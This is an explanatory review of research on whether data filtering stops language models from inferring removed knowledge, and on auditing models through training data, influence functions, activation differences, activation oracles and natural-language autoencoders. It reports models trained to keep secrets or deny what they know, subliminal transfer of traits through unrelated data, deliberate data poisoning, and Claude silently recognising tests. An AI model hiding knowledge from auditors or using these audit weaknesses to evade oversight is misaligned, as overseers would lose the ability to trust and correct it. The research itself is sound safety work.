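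In a forum discussion of the post, one commenter asked why Anthropic's view had changed, since the 2025 study had sounded positive. The commenter suggested that as models generalise better, they can infer the missing parts from what they already know. Another called this plausible but said there seemed to be no evidence for it. The first replied that a good argument is evidence, at least in the sense that it should make people more confident.

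The suggestion is more than speculation, because experiments on inductive OOCR show that the mechanism exists. But nobody in the discussion pointed to a case in which a model trained on filtered data had inferred something the filter removed. Wei's report doesn't establish one either, because the small effects it describes would also be expected if the filter missed many documents, if general science was enough for the test tasks, or if the models looked things up.

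The change in Anthropic's view may also be smaller than it appears. Its 2025 filter left the model with about two-thirds of its lead over guessing. A company could reasonably call that a successful proof of concept and still consider the effect small for preventing misuse.

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* joined the discussion and asked for details of Anthropic's work:

- Had the company run these experiments, or extrapolated from simpler ones?
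- Did it use a plain blocklist or several stages of filtering?
- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects?
- Did it test the models with textbook questions or with longer practical tasks?

The question about replacement matters because, in the co-author's experience, replacing the flagged documents with general biology prevented most of the loss of useful knowledge. The co-author was probably Kyle O'Brien, because the comment mentions research plans shared by EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, the Cambridge non-profit where O'Brien works.

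Other commenters pointed out that people worked out every existing dangerous technology from more basic knowledge, so a capable enough model could in principle do the same. A reader had raised a similar objection with O'Brien in 2025, adding that this could be prevented only by weakening the model's general knowledge or its reasoning.

This argument is about reasoning when someone asks a question, whereas inductive OOCR probably happens mostly during training. Rathi and Radford expect that a filtered model would have to reason at length in writing about the missing subject, which would give monitors more text to examine. But a model that had already inferred the fact during training could state it at once, leaving monitors only the answer to examine.

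### Removing a whole field

One response is to remove every document on a subject, whether or not it states anything dangerous, which also removes much of the implicit evidence. In the coin example, this would mean deleting every document that mentions the coin. How much this harms the model depends on how much of the field is useful for other purposes. Wei thought that doing this for biology and chemistry would make models much less useful for science. Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters made their models worse at everything, although larger models could recover some of the lost performance.

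Removing documents may do less harm than Wei feared, at least to general knowledge. EleutherAI reports that removing about 10% of the training data made little difference on most tests, and its researchers took this as a sign that removing too little is a more common mistake than removing too much. But those tests cover common sense, reading comprehension, and school and university subjects, which is less than a working scientist needs.

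A developer could also train a general model on filtered data, then train a copy on the removed documents for approved users. For some subjects, the public would have little use for the removed documents. Wei mentioned research papers on how developers control AI systems as a possible example, and Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI. Implicit evidence is a particular problem here because a model's own training examples can imply facts about how its developers grade it, and the developer can't delete those examples without giving up the training.

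### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of units, called modules, to every layer of the network, one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on text about a sensitive subject, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the module for that subject changes. Deleting the module afterwards removes what the model learned from that text.

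Each module can be on or off, so one training run with four sensitive subjects produces a model with 16 possible configurations. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject's documents. Deleting a module had a greater effect in larger models, as filtering did for Rathi and Radford. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products.

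GRAM avoids the need to train a separate model for each group of users, but it doesn't solve the problem of implied facts. Someone still has to label each document as sensitive or ordinary. If a document labeled ordinary contains a little evidence about a sensitive fact, that evidence changes the general weights, which remain after the module is removed. A related difficulty, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them cleanly.

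### Unlearning what can be deduced

Unlearning removes a chosen fact from a trained model. The simplest version targets only that fact, while a stricter version also targets other facts from which the model could deduce it.

Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Ann is Carl's grandmother. If the model has also learned that Ann is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carl's father, it can still deduce the removed fact. Removing either of these would block that deduction. But suppose the model has also learned that Ann is Dora's mother and that Dora is Ben's full sister. Then removing "Ann is Ben's mother" isn't enough, because the model can deduce it again. Removing "Ben is Carl's father" would work, since both deductions depend on it. An unlearning method has to find a set of facts whose removal blocks every such deduction while losing as little other knowledge as possible.

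Removing documents works against deductions because each one depends on a few identifiable facts. But a conclusion about a coin drawn from many recorded flips barely changes when any one flip is removed, and hundreds of different selections of flips would lead to the same conclusion. To prevent the inference, a method would have to remove nearly all the flips, and with them nearly everything the data contains about the coin.

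An unlearning method could instead target the model's conclusion. The developer wouldn't need to know which documents implied the fact, but would have to know what the model had inferred. Existing methods also tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it. In the GRAM experiments, a small amount of fine-tuning restored what unlearning had suppressed. Rathi and Radford found that their largest model needed 13 times as much training to relearn medicine after filtering with placeholders as after unlearning.

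### The experiment nobody has reported

Answering this question requires an experiment that removes explicit statements of a harmless fact from the pretraining data, varies how much implicit evidence for it remains, and tests whether the model still infers it. None of the filtering studies does this.

Researchers could invent several hundred place names and assign each one to a real town. Some documents would state which town a name referred to, and others would only imply it, for example by giving the length of a train journey, describing a local dish or mentioning a nearby river. Each name would have 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these indirect documents, scattered through ordinary pretraining text. The researchers would then run a real filter to remove the explicit statements and search the remaining text for any it missed.

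One training run would cover every level of evidence, since different names could have different amounts. The names with no evidence would show how often the model guesses correctly, and a few names with their explicit statements left in would show how well it does when the answer is in its training data. The real towns should range from famous to obscure, because GPT-3.5 was much better at identifying famous cities. The questions should test whether the model can name the town and whether it can use that knowledge, both with and without a chain of thought.

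The researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, and more than once at each size, because chance affects how well models generalise. A large laboratory could afford this. One participant in the forum discussion estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, about the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, costs around $20,000.

The most useful result would be how many documents that imply the town's identity a model needs before it can name the town, and how that number changes with model size. If the number stayed in the thousands, a filter could miss many of these documents without much harm. If it fell from thousands to dozens as models grew, a filter that worked on one model could fail on a larger one trained on the same data.

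## Can a model's knowledge be audited by examining its training data?

Someone who wants to know what a model has learned could examine its training data instead of the model. People can read and search documents, which they can't do with weights. An audit of this kind relies on at least one of three claims:

- A model doesn't know a fact that is absent from its data. Developers who filter data rely on this, as does anyone who searches a training set for a dangerous fact and feels reassured when nothing turns up.
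- Researchers can trace a model's output to the documents that caused it. Developers want this in order to find the source of a fault, and authors want it as a basis for payment.
- Reading the data shows what a model will learn from it. Companies rely on this when they screen data before training.

Most outsiders can't examine the training data. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, companies must list the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, but not the documents themselves. The summary is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. A list of websites may be enough for that, but it gives little indication of what a model could infer from the text.

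### Searching for a fact that nobody wrote down

A few developers do publish their training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match a model's answer word for word. This is a good way to find text a model may have memorised, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer.

Finding no match is even weaker evidence about a model's knowledge, because a model can learn facts that its data doesn't state. A search of the fine-tuning data for a statement that City 50337 is Paris would have found nothing, yet GPT-3.5 often named the city.

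It is less clear how often the rule fails for ordinary text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed something from the training data of small models, or never included it, and checked whether the models learned it anyway. Some models learned the odd word order of "a beautiful five days" from related constructions. Others recalled facts about pairs of things that never appeared together in the data, perhaps by guessing common answers or drawing on related facts. But when another team taught models invented words, the models learned the grammar from direct examples and not from indirect ones.

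A search is more useful to an auditor who already suspects something. Searching for "City 50337" would return all 5,045 documents about it, and a person with a map could probably identify the city from a few dozen of them. But, as with filtering, the auditor would first have to know that the label mattered.

### Estimating what each document contributed

Data attribution means estimating which training documents caused an output. The most direct test is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the outputs, but this takes a full training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. Let f be the log-probability of the model's answer, z a document and θ the model's weights. The influence of z on f is

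−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the document. Giving the document more weight in training pushes θ the opposite way, which is why there is a minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the loss on all the training data curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into an estimated movement, which is small in directions where the other documents hold the weights in place.
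- ∇f(θ) describes how the answer's log-probability changes as the weights move.

With suitable scaling, the product estimates how much the answer's log-probability would rise if the training data contained one more copy of the document.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so at that size it is too large to store or invert, and they used an approximation that treats the layers as independent. The method still requires a gradient for every document, and calculating these gradients now takes the most computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimate that ranking all the pretraining documents for a single question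 takes about as much computation as pretraining. They therefore sampled 5 million documents and scored them for 80 questions at once.

An influence of 1 means that another copy of the text would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Grosse and colleagues rarely found scores above 0.1, and for the eight answers whose scores they plotted, no text scored above 1. They concluded that the model had learned each of these answers from many texts. Even so, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence in a 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the answer.

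Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for a 35-billion-parameter model. They almost never contained the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to do the calculation, and a document that helped with one question usually helped with others of the same type.

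The mathematical questions are closer to inductive OOCR, because the model drew on many documents and relied less on each one. However, a document that shows how to calculate a slope states the method explicitly, so someone who reads a few of the top documents can tell what the model learned from them. A document that gives the distance from Santiago to City 50337 doesn't reveal that the city is Paris.

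Researchers also disagree about how accurate these scores are. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't always produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the documents that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and kept the cases that only the models trained with those documents got right. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the documents. On average the top-scoring documents were relevant, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

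That test requires the fact to come from specific documents, not from interactions between them. This restriction is sensible for checking whether the method works at all, but it excludes facts like the identity of City 50337.

### Why a scattered fact gives each document a tiny score

GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. If the probability was 1% before fine-tuning, the log-probability of the right answer rose by ln(0.56/0.01), or about 4.0. That is about 0.0008 for each of the 5,045 documents about the city, if they all contributed equally. Grosse and colleagues report a score of 0.055, about 70 times as high, for a text about economic growth that helped a model complete a sentence about how economists measure inflation. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets are different.

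Low scores wouldn't matter if the 5,045 documents still ranked highest. They might in the fine-tuning data, because they all contain the label. But a real secret may have no label, and its documents would have to outrank millions of others that resemble the question or the answer more closely. Grosse and colleagues also found that a text has almost no influence unless words related to the question come before words related to the answer. The documents about City 50337 never mention Paris, so it is hard to predict how influence functions would rank them, and none of these studies tested this.

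Adding up the influence scores of all 5,045 documents can badly misstate their combined effect. In the flat-map example, the program's guess settles where the gradients from the three distances cancel out, so their influence scores add up to zero. By that total, removing all three distances would change nothing, even though the program would then have no information about the place.

Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches such a point, so the sum wouldn't be exactly zero. The underlying problem still remains, because the formula estimates the effect of small changes near the finished weights, and removing everything the model knows about a city is a large change.

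### Scoring documents in groups

Newer methods try to correct the sum. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of documents in a group. Removing one of two near-duplicates has little effect because the other is still there, so adding their separate scores underestimates the effect of removing both. The extra term is largest for such pairs, and the city data contains many of these pairs because each fact appears in five wordings. In six combinations of dataset and small model, the corrected scores matched the results of retraining without the group much better than the plain sums did.

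Documents can also have opposite effects. One distance with a random error may move the model's estimate of City 50337 north while another moves it south, so their combined effect is near zero even though both matter. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) divides a group into clusters whose members have similar effects, then adjusts the weight of each cluster. This improved estimates of the group's effect, but the largest model tested was a small image classifier.

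Someone has to choose the group of documents before using either method. Testing every possible group is infeasible, because even 100 documents form more than 10³⁰ groups. When a fact is scattered across documents, finding the right group takes most of the effort.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, look for the training documents that increased a model's activation along a vector representing a concept, such as "evil", rather than those that made a particular answer more likely. They scored four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice, then removed the top-scoring examples and retrained. This reduced the unwanted trait more than removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. A simpler version, which only compares each document's activations with the vector, was about 20 times as fast.

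The auditor has to define the concept beforehand. That is reasonable for "evil", which a developer would want to check for anyway. But an auditor would have to suspect that City 50337 was Paris before thinking to make a vector for Paris.

Even a well-founded score may not show what the model learned from a document. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used influence scores to find the sources of a small model's toxic language. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers separated these and suppressed only the toxic passages during training,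 toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. They could do this because people can recognise toxic language once they find it, whereas a correct distance to an unnamed city looks harmless even on close inspection.

### When reading the data gives the wrong prediction

A person who reads every document can still fail to predict what a model will learn. A single coin flip, for example, reveals almost nothing about the coin. Models can also learn surprising things from documents whose content is obvious. Terry describes an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Emergent misalignment after training on insecure code is a similar case.

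In these cases, a reader can see the connection afterwards. The bird names are old-fashioned, and the code is bad. Anyone who collects the distances to City 50337 and has a map can work out which city it is. Subliminal learning is a different kind of failure, because no human reader can infer the trait from the data, however carefully they study it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning occurs when a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's data, though the data has no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the student chose the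 owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect was reliable only when the teacher and student started as the same model. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let Δ be a small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. The teacher's output on some prompt then differs from the original model's by JΔ, where the matrix J converts small changes in weights into changes in output. Training the student to copy that output moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

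Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst leaves it where it was. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, K, and the overlap becomes ΔᵀKᵀJΔ, which can have either sign. The calculation applies to teachers that acquired their trait through a small amount of fine-tuning, and Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It doesn't directly cover teachers that have only a prompt, although most later experiments use them.

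Transfer does not always require a shared start. Later researchers transferred traits between different models by using data on a wide range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues point out that some text in those experiments was still associated with the trait after filtering, so a careful reader might have noticed the connection.

Their own experiment was stricter. They had a teacher paraphrase 1,000 sentences and told it to preserve the meaning exactly. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. Some of the sentences had nothing to do with animals, while others insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table compares each student with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher that had no favourite.

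| Teacher's favourite | Increase after unrelated sentences | Increase after insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

A student model can therefore come to prefer dolphins by training on thousands of sentences that disparage them. However, the researchers tested insulting sentences only for the two animals, out of five, that had already shown a strong effect. A preference for an animal is also harmless, and nobody has yet repeated the paraphrase experiment with a dangerous trait. Still, inspecting the sentences would not have revealed the preference, while checking the teacher model that generated them might have, since its answers would have openly expressed a love of dolphins.

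An attacker could also exploit effects like these to plant a tendency in a dataset deliberately.

### How much depends on the training method?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is a fragile by-product of training with adapters. An adapter's rank is the number of separate directions in which it can change a layer. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a teacher's numbers, its preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and its preference for eagles at rank 64. Both preferences were weaker at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

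The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% without one. The original model named it 8.9% of the time. A tester who left out the system prompt could easily have concluded that the training had no effect.

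The effect also occurs without adapters, so it isn't just an artefact of them. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced it by training only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers, even in two Llama models that had barely changed with the usual adapters. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, did use adapters, and one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, named the teacher's animal almost every time after training on 30,000 lists of numbers. Nief and colleagues had used 10,000 and found no effect in Llama 3.1. The training method evidently makes a large difference to what a student picks up from the same kind of data, so a developer can't declare a dataset safe because one student trained on it seems unaffected.

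Hadley and Gultepe also added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student, and the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried the trait through meaningful associations, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because people say cats have nine lives, since it would have obscured those associations. The result suggests that accidental connections in the weights link the trait to the numbers. This would also explain why the student usually has to start as the same model as the teacher, since a different model would have different accidental connections.

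Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's. For example, numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of them a trait from the same group did, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. The account above gives no reason for a lion-loving teacher and a tiger-loving teacher to produce similar numbers, but the two findings may be compatible if the numbers are linked to a trait by accident and the student represents related traits in similar ways. Either way, an auditor who knew the teacher's trait could still be wrong about what the student would learn.

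### Turning a dataset back into a prompt

Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE that can reveal a hidden trait before anyone trains a student. It starts from the observation that data from a prompted teacher contains enough information, in theory, to identify the prompt. Suppose a model with system prompt s* generated the data, and an auditor tries out another prompt, s, on the same model. With unlimited data, the average loss is

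L(s) = E + D(s*, s).

Here E is the unpredictability of the teacher's own responses, which is the same whatever prompt the auditor tries. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the response probabilities under s differ from those under s*. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so no prompt can fit the data better than the original. Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, two different prompts never give exactly the same probabilities, so only the original has the lowest loss.

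So a list of numbers does imply the teacher's love of cats, but only to someone who can run the teacher's model. The difficulty is finding the right prompt among an astronomical number of possible ones. SALVE searches in three steps:

1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a soft prompt, which is 128 lists of numbers that take the place of the words in a system prompt. Training adjusts them to make the dataset as likely as possible.
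2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model often puts the soft prompt into ordinary words, though it sometimes falls back on a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.
3. It builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round the model proposes 64 continuations, and SALVE keeps the four that make a sample of 256 training examples most likely.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on numbers generated by teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. An earlier method that also has the model describe a soft prompt succeeded in 7, and the other methods they compared never did. With the recovered prompts, the model named the teacher's animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 4% with no prompt. SALVE also identified the animal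 in datasets that had little effect on a student trained in the usual way, so it is useful for checking data that might affect a different student.

SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search produced a description that named the animal but discarded it because a more general one fit the data better. The descriptions can also contain invented details. One prompt recovered from data that makes models flatter their users included a remark about being judgmental about carbs. Researchers had deliberately built all the datasets with hidden traits, so it isn't clear how well SALVE would work on ordinary data.

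Nobody has shown that SALVE can recover a scattered fact. The theoretical result gives no guarantee for the city data, because a program, not a prompted model, generated the distances. There is still some reason to expect success, since a model that has learned geography should predict the distances better if its prompt says that City 50337 is Paris. The original fine-tuning data would be a good first test. A single prompt would have to identify all five cities, or define 19 functions for the Functions task, which may be too much for a method that tends to recover only the most prominent features of a dataset.

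Pretraining data would be far harder to audit this way. If one document in 200,000 were about the city, as in the earlier example, about one in every 800 samples of 256 documents would contain such a document. The sentence that names the city would improve the fit in almost none of the samples, so the search would have no basis for keeping it.

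## Can overseers find inferred knowledge by questioning or inspecting the model?

If an auditor can't tell from the training data what a model has inferred, even with a method like SALVE, they can examine the model itself. Questioning it requires only chat access. An auditor who also has the weights can record the model's activations, then compare them with those of the model before training or use a second model to translate them into text. For most leading commercial models, only the developer has the weights.

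### Asking the model

A direct question works well when the auditor knows what to ask about. GPT-3.5 named the hidden city 56% of the time, but the researchers had put the city's label, "City 50337", in the question. An auditor who had never seen that label would have had no reason to ask about it. Many of the questions about behavioural self-awareness had the same limitation.

The form of the question matters too. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a favourite sport. The models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. GPT-5 had the opposite problem with reversed facts, which it could often recognise among several options but not produce. An auditor therefore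 can't assume that one form of question is always easier.

A model may also have learned to deny what it could report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. It said yes in 10.8% of trials. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model also named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. It detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms when the question asked only whether it noticed anything unusual than when the question explained the experiment.

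This experiment is relevant to inferred knowledge because training can teach a model to infer a city by adding only a steering vector. But the researchers injected these vectors, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can report one it learned in training.

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets, which makes questioning even harder. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the best method that didn't use the models' internals was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is". Presumably the models had learned to keep the secret only in their own replies. This method takes almost no effort, but an auditor has to suspect a secret before trying it.

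### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside-Out* that a model can contain a fact even when an auditor asks the right question many times and gets only wrong answers. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers, such as who wrote a certain book or whom someone married.

They measure a model's knowledge on each question by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. With two right answers ("Paris" and "the city of Paris") and three wrong ones, there are six pairs. If a scoring method scores the right answer higher in five of them, the model's knowledge score is 5/6.

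The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's outputs, such as how likely it is to produce a given answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. Internal scores come from a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. They trained it on other questions, so it couldn't memorise the answers.

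The internal scores showed more knowledge than any external score in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it in any of the samples.

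People also know things they can't report, but psychologists can't run a classifier on a participant's memory. The classifier only scores answers that someone supplies, however, which limits its use to auditors. An auditor trying to identify "City 50337" could give it a list of the world's cities, but would have no such list for a secret of an unknown kind. Gekhman and colleagues also tested ordinary facts about books, marriages, manufacturers and record labels, not facts that the models had inferred.

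### Comparing the model before and after training

An auditor with two versions of a model can look for what changed without guessing the subject first. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

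δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after − hⱼ before),

where hⱼ is the list of activations at token j in the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so most differences specific to one text should cancel out in the average, leaving any shift that fine-tuning made everywhere.

The researchers examined this shift in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and recorded the words it produced. They also used it as a steering vector while the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from lists of numbers in which no reader could have detected it. Both methods made the preference easy to find. The first produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With steering, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line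 about "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an AI agent running on GPT-5, without telling it what the fine-tuning was about. The agent could also send prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only send prompts, and specific details over 30 times as well. The second ratio is so large partly because the prompt-only agents must hardly ever have found the details.

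The method seems to work because the documents in a narrow dataset all share a concept, and a model can predict them better by favouring that concept all the time, even in unrelated text. When the researchers removed the shift, the model got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting other text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned less of what it was meant to learn.

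The method still partly works when half the training data is ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues tried it on models for which the other half was bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An agent using the differences scored an average of 2 out of 5, which is enough to identify the subject but not to notice that anything is wrong with the model.

A single fact learned among many in pretraining would be much harder to find. The auditor would have no earlier version of the model that lacks only that fact. An untrained network has only random weights, and between any two copies saved during pretraining, the model would have learned many other things. The fact would also probably have no effect on unrelated text, and a random sample of texts would rarely mention City 50337. The auditor would already have to know about that label to choose texts that contain it.

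A trace can also be present and unreadable. Wang and colleagues found a vector for Tokyo, but the words it most directly promoted had nothing to do with Japan. Adding such a vector while the model writes, as Minder and colleagues did, might reveal more.

### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues start with a copy of the model they want to inspect and train an adapter on it. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the second layer, they add an activation v from the other model, scaled to the length of the activation h that is already there:

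h′ = h + |h| v/|v|.

The oracle trains on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about a system prompt it isn't shown, such as what tone the assistant has been told to use. In others, it answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the text that produced the activations. Researchers can generate as many examples of this last task as they like because it needs no human labels. None of the training uses activations from a fine-tuned model.

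The most relevant test used 20 of the secret-keeping models, each a copy of Gemma 2 9B trained to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data, so the models had to infer it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting activations. The training data was 90% ordinary chat, so the result is less likely to depend on the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

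Other models had inferred the user's gender from training examples and learned to deny knowing it. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts identified the gender 91% of the time with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Guessing would be right about half the time. Adding the other training tasks made oracles less sensitive to choices like the learning rate.

These results still depended on the researchers knowing what kind of secret each model had and asking the oracle about it directly. Oracles can also do much worse than the model they inspect. They identified an attribute such as favourite food about 14% of the time for the three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 when given only the name of one of the invented people. The open models could answer over 80% of such questions, so an oracle is mainly useful when a model won't answer.

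Oracles often give wrong answers, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to indicate uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check. One remedy is to sample several answers to the same question and keep an answer only if enough of the samples agree on it.

A correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. This would matter less for City 50337, because the label doesn't reveal the city, but the auditor would still have to check how often the oracle answers "Paris" for other labels. A failure to name the city is also inconclusive. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in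 the activations and the oracle being able to state it, so the oracle, like the model it inspects, may fail to report information it has access to.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without an auditor having to ask a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, though they did become more informative as it went on. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the input text. An auditor can catch that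 error by reading the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning.

### Finding a hidden motivation

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games in 2025 to test methods like these. Developers train a model to have a trait that it won't reveal when asked, and auditors try to find it. In the game that Anthropic used for its autoencoders, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor, an AI agent, had to find the single hidden motivation behind them all.

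In earlier rounds, some interpretability tools had enabled auditors to win by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the training data responsible. Without access to that data, agents with the new autoencoders found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the autoencoders, even when those agents had other interpretability tools.

The rounds without training data are the better guide to inferred knowledge, because there may be no training document that reveals an inferred fact. In those rounds, even the best agents failed at least 85% of the time on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, so the tools still need much improvement. The game didn't test for a merely implied fact, though, because earlier auditors could recognise the misaligned data once they found it.

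The autoencoders have also helped researchers who didn't know what to search for in the data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data that caused this.

These descriptions may also reveal what a model has recognised about its overseers. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, they showed signs that it recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary use. That low figure is good evidence that the descriptions don't mention tests at random. But a model could recognise a test from clues in the prompt, so these figures don't show that it inferred anything about testing from its training data.

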